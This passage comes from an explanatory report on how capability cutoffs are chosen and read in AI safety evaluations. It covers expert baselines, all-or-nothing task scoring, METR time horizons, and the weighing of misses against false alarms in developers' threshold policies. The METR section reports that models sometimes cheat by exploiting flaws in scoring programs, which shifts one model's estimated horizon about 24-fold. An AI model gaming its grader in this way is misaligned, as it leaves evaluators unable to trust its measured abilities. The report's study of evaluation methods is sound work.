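Such comparisons are still difficult to interpret with newer models. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models outscored experts, but the experts had only the internet. The result suggests that, on those questions, a model can make up for a lack of training. It doesn't show that novices with models match experts who use the same models, and that comparison is needed to judge whether expertise still gives an attacker an advantage.

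Which score evaluators use as the cutoff matters as much as whose scores they use. Suppose the internet-only group in the invented study were 25 experts who served as the baseline. "Expert level" could then refer to any of three scores. The obvious one is the experts' mean of 5, which 67% of the people with the model would reach. If evaluators want to know whether someone matches a very good expert, they could use a higher score. The top 10% of experts score at least 7.6, which 20% of the people with the model would reach. The best of 25 experts would typically score about 8.9, which only 6% would reach.

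Stricter baselines are also harder to measure precisely. With 25 experts, the typical chance error is about 0.4 points for the mean and about 0.7 points for the score that marks the top 10%. Evaluators who want a stricter baseline therefore need to test more experts.

A baseline justifies a cutoff only if it fits the claim being made. If the claim is that a model gives novices the knowledge of an expert, the scores of experts with their usual tools are a sensible standard. If the claim is that the model gives novices no meaningful help, novices who use it should be compared with novices who don't. A model could score far below experts and still help novices a great deal, because novices may score even lower.

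### Arbitrary and conventional cutoffs

Asking whether anyone had a reason to choose a particular cutoff, or to keep using it, is more useful than asking whether it is arbitrary. People often call a cutoff arbitrary when they mean only that a slightly different value would have been just as good, which is true of nearly every cutoff, including the voting age.

Altman and Royston list several common sources of cutoffs in medicine. Some cutoffs are widely recognised, such as a body mass index above 25 for "overweight". Researchers also use round numbers, especially for age, or copy a cutoff from an earlier study. Otherwise, they usually take the median of their own sample. Altman and Royston prefer any of these methods to trying several cutoffs and choosing the most convincing result, which they say researchers should never do.

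Some of these sources suit a safety test better than others. If the cutoff is the median, about half the sample will pass however good or bad the answers are, so the pass rate does not indicate whether anyone came close to succeeding. A round number, such as 60% of questions correct, is little better if nobody has explained what a model that reaches it can do. Both cutoffs are arbitrary in the stronger sense, and so are cutoffs that analysts choose because of the results they give.

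Nothing sudden happens to a person's health at a body mass index of 25, but studies that use the same cutoff can compare their results. Any nearby number would have worked, but changing it now would make new results harder to compare with old ones. A cutoff in AI evaluation can be defensible for the same reason if evaluators fix it in advance and use it repeatedly with the same tasks, rubric and standard of grading. If the tasks become easier or the graders more generous, the same score reflects less capability than before, and results that use the same cutoff look comparable when they aren't.

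OpenAI had a reason to choose a cutoff near 10, but none for 8 in particular. A cutoff of 8 would be better justified in a later study that used the same tasks and rubric, because readers could see whether more people reached 8 with a newer model than with GPT-4.

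## Pass-or-fail scoring of AI tasks

When a model attempts a long task by itself, evaluators often count the attempt as a pass only if every part works. This puts the cutoff at the top of the scale, so a model that completes 31 of 32 steps gets the same failing score as one that completes none. Steady progress can then look like a long period of no progress followed by a sudden jump.

### Small errors in long tasks

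Suppose a task has k steps and a model completes each one with probability p. If the steps are independent and a single failure ruins the attempt, the model completes the whole task with probability p^k. If p is 90%, the model completes a two-step task 81% of the time and a 32-step task about 3% of the time.

| Success rate at each step | Average steps completed before a failure | Attempts that complete all 32 steps | Chance of no completions in 10 attempts |
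|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% | 99% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% | 71% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 12% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% | Under 0.1% |

Counting successful steps would show steady improvement from one row to the next, but an evaluator who counted only completed tasks would see almost none until the model succeeded at about 90% of steps. Even then, ten attempts would probably produce no completed tasks.

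The jump in completions is still real. If an unfinished task is worthless, a model that finishes half the time is far more useful, or more dangerous, than one that finishes 3% of the time. But the earlier models' scores of zero are misleading, because models that score zero can differ in how close they came to finishing.

Real tasks rarely fit the formula exactly. A model that detects and corrects its mistakes will finish more often than p^k predicts. Steps also differ in difficulty. If a model always completes 31 steps and completes the remaining one 10% of the time, its completion rate is 10%, and that rate will rise only as fast as the model improves at that one step. The sharp rise in the table happens only when the model sometimes fails at each of many steps.

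### The dispute over emergent abilities

This argument became prominent in AI research through a dispute about language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They said that researchers therefore could not predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Typically, models perform no better than chance until they reach a certain size, and larger models perform far better. If dangerous abilities appeared this way, tests of current models would give little warning that later models would have them.

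Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. A language model writes its answer in tokens (words or parts of words), and exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token is right. If the chance that each token is right rises smoothly as models grow, the chance that the whole answer is right can stay near zero and then rise steeply. When they scored arithmetic answers by how many tokens needed correcting, the scores improved gradually instead of jumping.

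They also argued that small tests hide the abilities of weak models. For example, a model that answers 1 question in 1,000 correctly has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. A larger test would show that its ability was low but not zero. Finally, they deliberately produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks just by choosing a suitable way to score them.

As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out, their claim was about predictability: if unpredictability is what makes an ability emergent, and a graded score makes the improvement predictable, then the emergence is a mirage. They did not say that researchers should stop using all-or-nothing scores. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they also accepted that some real jumps might exist.

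Part of their evidence came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, where they found no emergent abilities under most scoring methods. But their argument against one cutoff relied on another, a minimum "emergence score" for what counted as a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, questions this method with the example of four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Dividing the total rise of 85 points by the median rise from one model to the next, 10 points, gives an emergence score of 8.5. That was below the threshold Schaeffer and colleagues used, so they would not have counted the leap from 20% to 90% as emergence.

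Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested whether jumps disappear under graded scores. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects, and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. They scored copies of models saved at different points in training in three ways:

- Accuracy gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
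- The probability of the correct choice gives credit for how much confidence the model places in the right option, even if it prefers another.
- The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 25% scores 0.75. A model that gives the right one 70% and the others 10% each scores 0.12.

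In all three, performance began to improve only when the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level. On these tests, graded scores would not have given an earlier warning than accuracy did.

This shows that the p^k argument can't explain every jump. It doesn't contradict the argument, because a multiple-choice question requires only one choice, so there are no small errors to compound. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* likewise reports sudden changes in small models, using continuous measures of what happens inside them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

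Researchers therefore can't assume that a graded score always reveals progress before a model starts to pass. But when a task has many steps, recording how far the model gets takes little effort and often gives some warning.

### Partial and complete success in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Successive models completed more steps on average, but none completed all 32 until April 2026, when the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done so in 3 of 10 attempts. The completion rate alone would have shown no improvement until it rose from zero to 30%.

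If every step were equally difficult and independent, a completion rate of 30% would require a success rate of about 96% at each step. But 3 completions in 10 attempts are consistent with a true completion rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, which corresponds to a success rate of 92% to 99% at each step. A model that usually finishes the task could therefore differ from one that rarely does by too little to notice in a test of a single step.

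As with marks out of 10, the same average can come from very different results. An average of 16 steps on a 32-step task could mean that every attempt stopped halfway, or that half of them finished and the rest failed immediately. Evaluators can distinguish these cases by reporting how far each attempt got, as well as the average and the number of completions.

The same ambiguity affects tests of ordinary computer work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer. If that is a pass rate, the model finished nearly three-quarters of the tasks. If it is an average of partial credit, the model could have finished anywhere from none of the tasks, by completing 72.6% of each, to 72.6% of them, by getting no credit on the rest. Average partial credit is therefore only an upper limit on the share of tasks a model finished, so a reader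 needs both the average and the pass rate.

The type of score can affect how large one model's lead over another appears. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's partial-credit score on one test of professional work was 5.5 percentage points higher than that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI said that Astra passed at more than twice Fable's rate on a legal test in which each piece of work had to meet every requirement.

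The tests contained different tasks, so Astra may have had a larger advantage in law. But a small advantage could also double the pass rate. If a piece of legal work must meet 20 independent requirements to pass, a model that meets each one 90% of the time will pass 12% of the time, and a model that meets each one 93.5% of the time will pass 26% of the time.

Some tests also require a model to succeed repeatedly. On a test of financial and business analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy could have been anywhere from 62.5%, if it never answered the other questions correctly, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. Requiring five correct answers makes sense for a person who needs reliable work, but it suits a safety test less well if an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

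### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, combines pass-or-fail results from many tasks into one measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. It does not measure how long the AI works, and AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

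*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people about a second and the longest 30 hours.

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks with no human attempts, researchers estimated the length.
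2. An AI agent attempts each task about eight times.
3. The researchers turn every attempt into a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only two possible outcomes. For most of the others, the cutoff is the target score that the human participants were trying to reach. For seven research tasks with a fixed length of eight hours, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.
4. They fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
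5. They find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The curve is logistic, which means it has an S shape that stays between 0% and 100%. If t is the length of a task and h is the agent's time horizon, the predicted chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))).

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β separately for each agent. It gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar tasks so that the group doesn't dominate the result.

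Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, according to the study's figures as cited in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025). On a curve with almost exactly these values, halving the length of a task doubles the odds of success.

| Length of task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
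| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

An evaluator could take the time horizon from any row. For the same agent, someone who wanted reliable work might report 15 minutes, while someone worried about an attacker who could try many times might report four hours.

An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even when that length is its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes always succeeded at about a third of tasks that were 90 minutes to 3 hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% figure therefore doesn't show whether the agent would succeed every time or never at a particular dangerous task of that length.

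### The choice of success rate

METR's main measure uses a 50% success rate because, as Ord explains, that is the easiest rate to estimate reliably. Much useful work requires a higher rate, so Kwa and colleagues also calculated 80% horizons and found them 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons. But the two grew at nearly the same speed, with the 50% horizon doubling every 207 days since 2019 and the 80% horizon every 204 days.

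In the formula, the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by a number that depends only on β. If β is the same for every model, that number is constant and both horizons must double at the same rate. The closeness of the two doubling times, 204 and 207 days, therefore shows that the curves did not become much steeper or flatter between 2019 and 2025, though their slope could change in later models.

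Ord offers a simpler explanation of the results, closely related to the p^k argument. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by how long a human would take, and any failure ruins the task. The 50% horizon is then a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

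Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. If horizons doubled every seven months, agents would take about four years to go from completing tasks of a given length half the time to completing them 99% of the time.

Ord says his curve fits the data about as well as METR's, although he did not test this formally. The two differ most on long tasks, so the choice of curve matters when assessing whether an agent can occasionally complete a very long one. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the METR-style curve in the table predicts success on 20% of four-hour tasks, whereas Ord's predicts about 6%.

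Ord's model also fits people less well. In METR's data, people completed about half of 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant failure rate would predict about 6% success at 12 hours. They succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but Ord notes that combining people of different abilities could produce the same pattern.

METR does not report a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could seriously distort the result.

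### What counts as a success

The cutoff that turns each attempt into a pass or a fail also affects the horizon. In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues kept the graded scores and measured the horizon as the task length at which an agent's average score was 0.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose from about one hour to nearly two.

They thought averaging graded scores overstated what recent models could do, because an average score of 0.5 is usually easier to reach than human-level performance half the time. They also thought it exaggerated the speed of progress, because long tasks were more likely to have graded scores. But they saw an advantage in using graded scores for the seven eight-hour research tasks, because these gave more information than a pass or fail.

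On those seven tasks, GPT-4o passed none of its attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 4%, and OpenAI's o3, released less than two months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 40%. The near-zero pass rates may have hidden earlier progress, but some of the increase was probably real, since Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was above the long-run trend even with graded scores.

Cheating also makes success harder to define. A model can sometimes get a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. METR looks for such attempts using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the scores.

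For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended on how METR classified cheating. Its June 2026 estimates of the model's 50% horizon were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. Counting cheating as failure gives the shortest horizon, and counting it as success gives the longest, about 24 times as long. Neither choice is obviously right, because a model that cheats hasn't shown whether it can do the task.

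The two higher figures are also far above the length of the longest tasks in METR's collection at the time, which took people about 30 hours. METR already considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks. When a collection has few long tasks, changing the results of a few attempts can greatly shift the point where the curve crosses 50%.

Automatic scoring can also give higher scores than a person would. A program can pass all its tests and still need more work before anyone would use it. In other research, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

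### The shape of the curve

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems and 228 tasks, using a curve that could be steep in some places and flat in others.

The curve was almost flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so tasks in that range that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI. An AI therefore needs much less improvement to move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

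Suppose, for example, that an AI succeeds at 55% of 2-minute tasks and 45% of 30-minute tasks, and its success rate falls evenly with each doubling of length between them. Its 50% horizon is about 8 minutes. If a new version does 5 percentage points better at every length, its horizon is 30 minutes. This modest improvement nearly quadruples the horizon because the original success rates were close to the 50% cutoff across a wide range of task lengths.

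Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on groups of tasks they had left out of the fitting. Their curves predicted success better than METR-style curves on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these systems fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest systems.

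They did not challenge the exponential growth in time horizons. They also calculated a general ability score for each AI, without converting ability into human time, and rescaled the scores to match METR's chart. The rescaled scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, so the chart may be a good measure of progress in general ability on these tasks, even where the number of minutes is misleading.

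Their analysis also gives a reason for caution about longer tasks. Nobody knows whether the relationship between human time and difficulty will remain steady beyond a day of work. If it flattened again, a small improvement could look like a huge increase in the time horizon.

They also found that repeated attempts at the same task were not independent, which is another problem with METR's statistics. If the attempts had been independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all passes or all fails, but 83% were. Repeating a task therefore adds less information than it seems to, and six passes out of six on one task are not six independent pieces of evidence about a model's ability.

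### Trend and level

Most changes to METR's method have affected the doubling time less than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a LessWrong forum post, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

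An error that affects every model equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the slope. For example, METR might have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test. If it did, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent models' true horizons would have grown faster than METR estimated.

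The choice of people matters as well as their number. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own programming problems, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. Models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. The same model could thus have a time horizon of several hours based on a new contractor's times and well under an hour based on the times of someone who knows the project.

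Changing the tasks can also change the trend. Among models released in 2024, the time horizon doubled every 143 days on METR's tasks but about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of problems from public software projects. Kwa and colleagues thought the estimates of how long people needed for the easiest SWE-bench problems were too low, which would make early models look weaker and progress look faster.

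The pace has increased since the 2025 study. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new results that METR published in November 2026 and warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information and says that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

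METR added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also tested models on work that requires more judgement. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A time horizon of a week on tasks that a program can check is therefore poor evidence that a model can do a week of research.

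Results from real work also suggest that agents can handle only much shorter tasks than METR's estimates indicate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks at the company without help. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, the agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, while METR's new estimates for leading models were around a working week. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because real tasks often depend on project knowledge that METR deliberately makes unnecessary, and the lengths of OpenAI's tasks were estimates.

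These four percentages also show how a trend can depend on the chosen success rate. If we fit METR's kind of curve and use the middle of each range as the task length, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, but the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The agents improved more on the longer tasks, which made the curve flatter, and the two horizons grow by the same factor only if the slope stays the same. These estimates are rough, because each curve uses only two points and extends to much shorter tasks.

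In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's time horizons and the forecasts based on them greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He finds that the 80%-success horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, the gap between tests and real work is widening, and the trend on METR's tasks is a poor guide to the trend in research.

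Forecasts based on these results depend mainly on the trend rather than the level. Kwa and colleagues calculated when AI might reach a 50% horizon of one working month, starting from a horizon of 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1 and a doubling time of about seven months. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be only about 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

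Whether a model triggers a safety rule with a fixed limit depends on the level of its estimated horizon. If a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a 50% horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been well below the limit with an estimate of 11.3 hours and well above it with an estimate of 71 hours.

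## Deciding that a model has crossed a capability threshold

Most safety policies describe capability thresholds in words, and few set a limit as exact as 40 hours. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a typical example, the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### From words to test scores

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the thresholds that three leading developers had set for cyberattacks:

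| Developer | Threshold for cyberattacks, in summary |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, the model finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develops ways to exploit them, or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
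| Google DeepMind | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic | None since February 2026. An earlier policy described a worrying capability but left the exact threshold undecided |

None of this wording contains a number, so anyone applying OpenAI's Critical level has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended they must be. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow, so a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

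Even a good test can leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anterola and colleagues consider the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step cyber range the best public proxy for the abilities that cyber thresholds describe, though not a direct estimate of success in real cybercrime. Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. This result doesn't show whether it had reached OpenAI's Critical level, because the range simulates a single network, while OpenAI's definition concerns many real systems and doesn't specify a completion rate.

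A developer can connect the wording of a capability threshold to a test by choosing two cutoff scores. A score at or above the higher cutoff rules the capability in, and a score below the lower one rules it out. If the score falls between them, the developer has to run more tests, ask experts to judge, or take precautions without knowing whether the model has the capability.

The two cutoffs may need different tests. Suppose the threshold is whether a model can help novices make a biological weapon. A model that fails a basic laboratory quiz probably can't guide anyone through much harder work, but passing the quiz is only weak evidence that it can. Failing isn't conclusive either, since OpenAI's results for GPT-4o suggested that a model can score badly by itself and still help a person. A trial in which novices attempt a harmless version of the whole procedure is better for showing that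 a model has reached the threshold. If people with the model succeed far more often than people without it, the model has probably reached it. If they don't, the trial may just have been too small.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition an outsider could measure.

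A measurable condition can be an observable result rather than a number. "Novices complete the whole procedure in a supervised trial" would be easier to check than "severe", although someone would still have to decide how many novices. The low scores also reflect a demanding standard, because the other industries have had decades to develop their practices. The researchers scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do.

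Stelling and colleagues want each policy to specify the level a measure of safeguards must reach once a measure of risk reaches a given level. For example, a policy might require safeguards to block 99% of dangerous requests if the model answers 80% of the questions on a weapons test correctly. Outsiders could check such a rule, but the developer would have to justify both numbers. Another obstacle, Anterola and colleagues point out, is that companies often use their own private tests. Outsiders who can't see the questions can't tell whether a model has reached the cutoff, even if they know what the cutoff is.

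### Errors near the cutoff

Suppose a developer announces that a model crosses the threshold if it answers at least 80 of 100 questions correctly. The model's true rate is the share it would get right if the developer could ask an unlimited number of similar questions. A particular set of 100 may be easier or harder for the model than similar questions usually are, so the model can score below 80 even if its true rate is above 80%, or the reverse.

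| True rate | Chance of scoring 80 or more |
|---|---|
| 70% | 2% |
| 75% | 15% |
| 78% | 37% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 82% | 75% |
| 85% | 93% |
| 90% | Over 99% |

A model with a true rate of 78% is below the threshold but passes 37% of the time (a false alarm). A model with a true rate of 82% is above the threshold but fails 25% of the time (a miss). The test is reliable for models whose true rates are far from the threshold.

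The developer could use these probabilities to set the two cutoffs. A model with a true rate of exactly 80% would score 72 or lower only about 3% of the time, and 87 or higher about 5% of the time. Scores up to 72 are good evidence that the model is below the threshold, and scores from 87 are good evidence that it is above. The 14 scores from 73 to 86 are inconclusive. With 1,000 questions, the inconclusive range would shrink to about 78% to 82% correct.

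A longer test reduces only sampling error. If the questions are a poor guide to the real danger, or the evaluators gave the model worse tools than an attacker would have, asking ten times as many questions will make the score more precise but won't fix either problem.

Most policies rely on several tests, so the developer also has to decide how to combine them. Suppose there are five tests like the one above, and a model has the same true rate on each. If passing any one test is enough to cross the threshold, a model with a true rate of 78% will be wrongly judged to have crossed it 90% of the time. If a model must pass all five, that error will almost never happen, but a model with a true rate of 82%, which should cross, will do so only 23% of the time. A developer could therefore change the verdict without changing any published cutoff, by changing how many tests a model must pass.

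### The costs of misses and false alarms

A cutoff of 80 gives equal weight to false alarms and misses. But a miss could do far more harm than a false alarm, which might only delay a useful product or restrict it unnecessarily.

Let p be the probability that the model has really crossed the threshold, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the cost of a miss:

1. If the developer strengthens its safeguards, it makes a mistake only if the model has not crossed. The expected cost of that mistake is (1 − p) × F.
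2. If the developer does nothing, it makes a mistake only if the model has crossed. The expected cost is p × M.
3. Acting is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

If the two errors are equally harmful, the developer should act when a crossing is more likely than not. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should act at any probability above 10%, and if a miss is 99 times as harmful, at any probability above 1%.

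A test score is not a probability, so the developer also needs an estimate of how likely a crossing was before the test. In a simple case, the model has a true rate of either 78%, just below the threshold, or 82%, just above it, and the developer considers these equally likely. After the test, the probability that the model has crossed depends on its score:

| Score out of 100 | Probability that the model has crossed |
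|---|---|
| 65 | 2% |
| 71 | 9% |
| 72 | 12% |
| 75 | 22% |
| 79 | 43% |
| 85 | 78% |

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act on any score of 72 or more, even though the capability threshold is still 80%. If earlier evidence had put the chance of a crossing at only 10%, the developer should wait for a score of 81. The best cutoff for acting therefore depends on how bad each error is and how likely the developer already thought a crossing was.

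In this example, the developer also loses information by recording only a pass or a fail. With a cutoff of 80, scores of 65 and 79 are both fails, but the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is 2% at 65 and 43% at 79. Someone who knew only that the model had failed would put the chance at about 28%.

The hardest part of using the rule is estimating how bad each kind of error would be. M should include only the harm that acting would prevent. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm but the stronger safeguards would prevent only half the harm, the developer should act when the probability is above 18%, not 10%.

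People may also disagree about how bad each error is because the consequences fall on different people. A developer bears most of the cost of delaying its own product, while the public bears most of the harm from a dangerous one. If the developer counted only a third of the harm from a miss, it would wait until the probability reached 25%. This is a reason to let someone outside the company set the ratio, or at least to publish it. A developer that declares a model below the threshold without giving a ratio has still chosen how to weigh the two errors, but nobody else can examine that choice.

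### Early warnings and precautionary designations

Because developers test models only periodically and safeguards take time to build, a developer can set an early-warning cutoff, a score below the threshold at which it starts preparing safeguards. Suppose the threshold is a score of 80, scores rise by 2 points a month, the developer tests every three months, and safeguards take four months to prepare. A model that just misses the early-warning cutoff might gain 6 points before the next test and 8 more while the developer prepares. The early-warning cutoff should therefore be no higher than 66.

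Stelling and colleagues recommend such safety margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. But a margin based on past progress offers little protection against a sudden jump, and all-or-nothing scores can stay near zero until shortly before a model succeeds. A wider margin gives more protection but causes more false alarms, so its size, like the decision itself, should depend on how much harm a missed capability or a false alarm would do.

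A developer can also treat a model as having crossed a threshold before any test shows that it has. According to Reuters in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level.

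In August, OpenAI restricted the work because it could not show that the model was below the threshold. This reverses the usual burden of proof, which makes sense when failing to detect a model above the threshold is much worse than restricting one below it.

But "cannot rule out" does not specify a cutoff, so a developer could use the phrase whether the probability that a model has reached the level is 2% or 40%. Weighing misses against false alarms would justify acting at 2% only if a miss were at least 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Taken literally, the phrase could apply to almost any capable model, because no test reduces the probability to zero. Outsiders could check the rule only if the developer stated how small the probability must be before it considers the level ruled out.

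### Thresholds on the pace of progress

Anterola and colleagues base their proposed thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons on expected harm. They take a different approach to the automation of AI research, which could make many other dangers worse but doesn't lead to one particular kind of harm. Their rule has three steps:

1. Measure AI progress.
2. Establish how fast progress has been, as a baseline trend.
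3. Determine whether a new model breaks the trend.

They argue that this would give all companies a common minimum standard, compatible with the wording the three leading developers already use. Any company could still set a stricter threshold.

Anthropic has published a similar calculation for its own models, using an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A straight line fitted to the scores of eight of its leading models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line, which put it roughly five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released later, was only about 1 point above the line, well within normal variation.

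It is unclear from these results whether Anthropic had broken its trend. Mythos Preview could have been the start of faster progress, or it could have been a single jump, perhaps because Anthropic had built an unusually large model. Opus 4.7 doesn't show that progress had returned to normal, because it was not Anthropic's strongest model and so did not move the frontier. A rule would need to specify how many models must be above the trend line, and by how much, before the trend counts as broken.

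The choice of scale can also create or remove an apparent acceleration. Suppose a model's time horizon rises from one hour to two hours in one year, and from two hours to four in the next. The yearly gain has doubled from one hour to two, but progress is steady if it is measured in doublings, at one a year. Points on a capability index depend on similar choices by its designers.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

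*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet a capability threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate.

Doubling researchers' productivity may not double the pace of progress, because extra work doesn't always produce extra progress. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than more staff or computing power, caused a substantial part of the doubling, and it must seem likely that progress would accelerate even more if the trend continued. The factor of 2 is a numerical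 cutoff, but several of the conditions around it require judgement.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR reviewed the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

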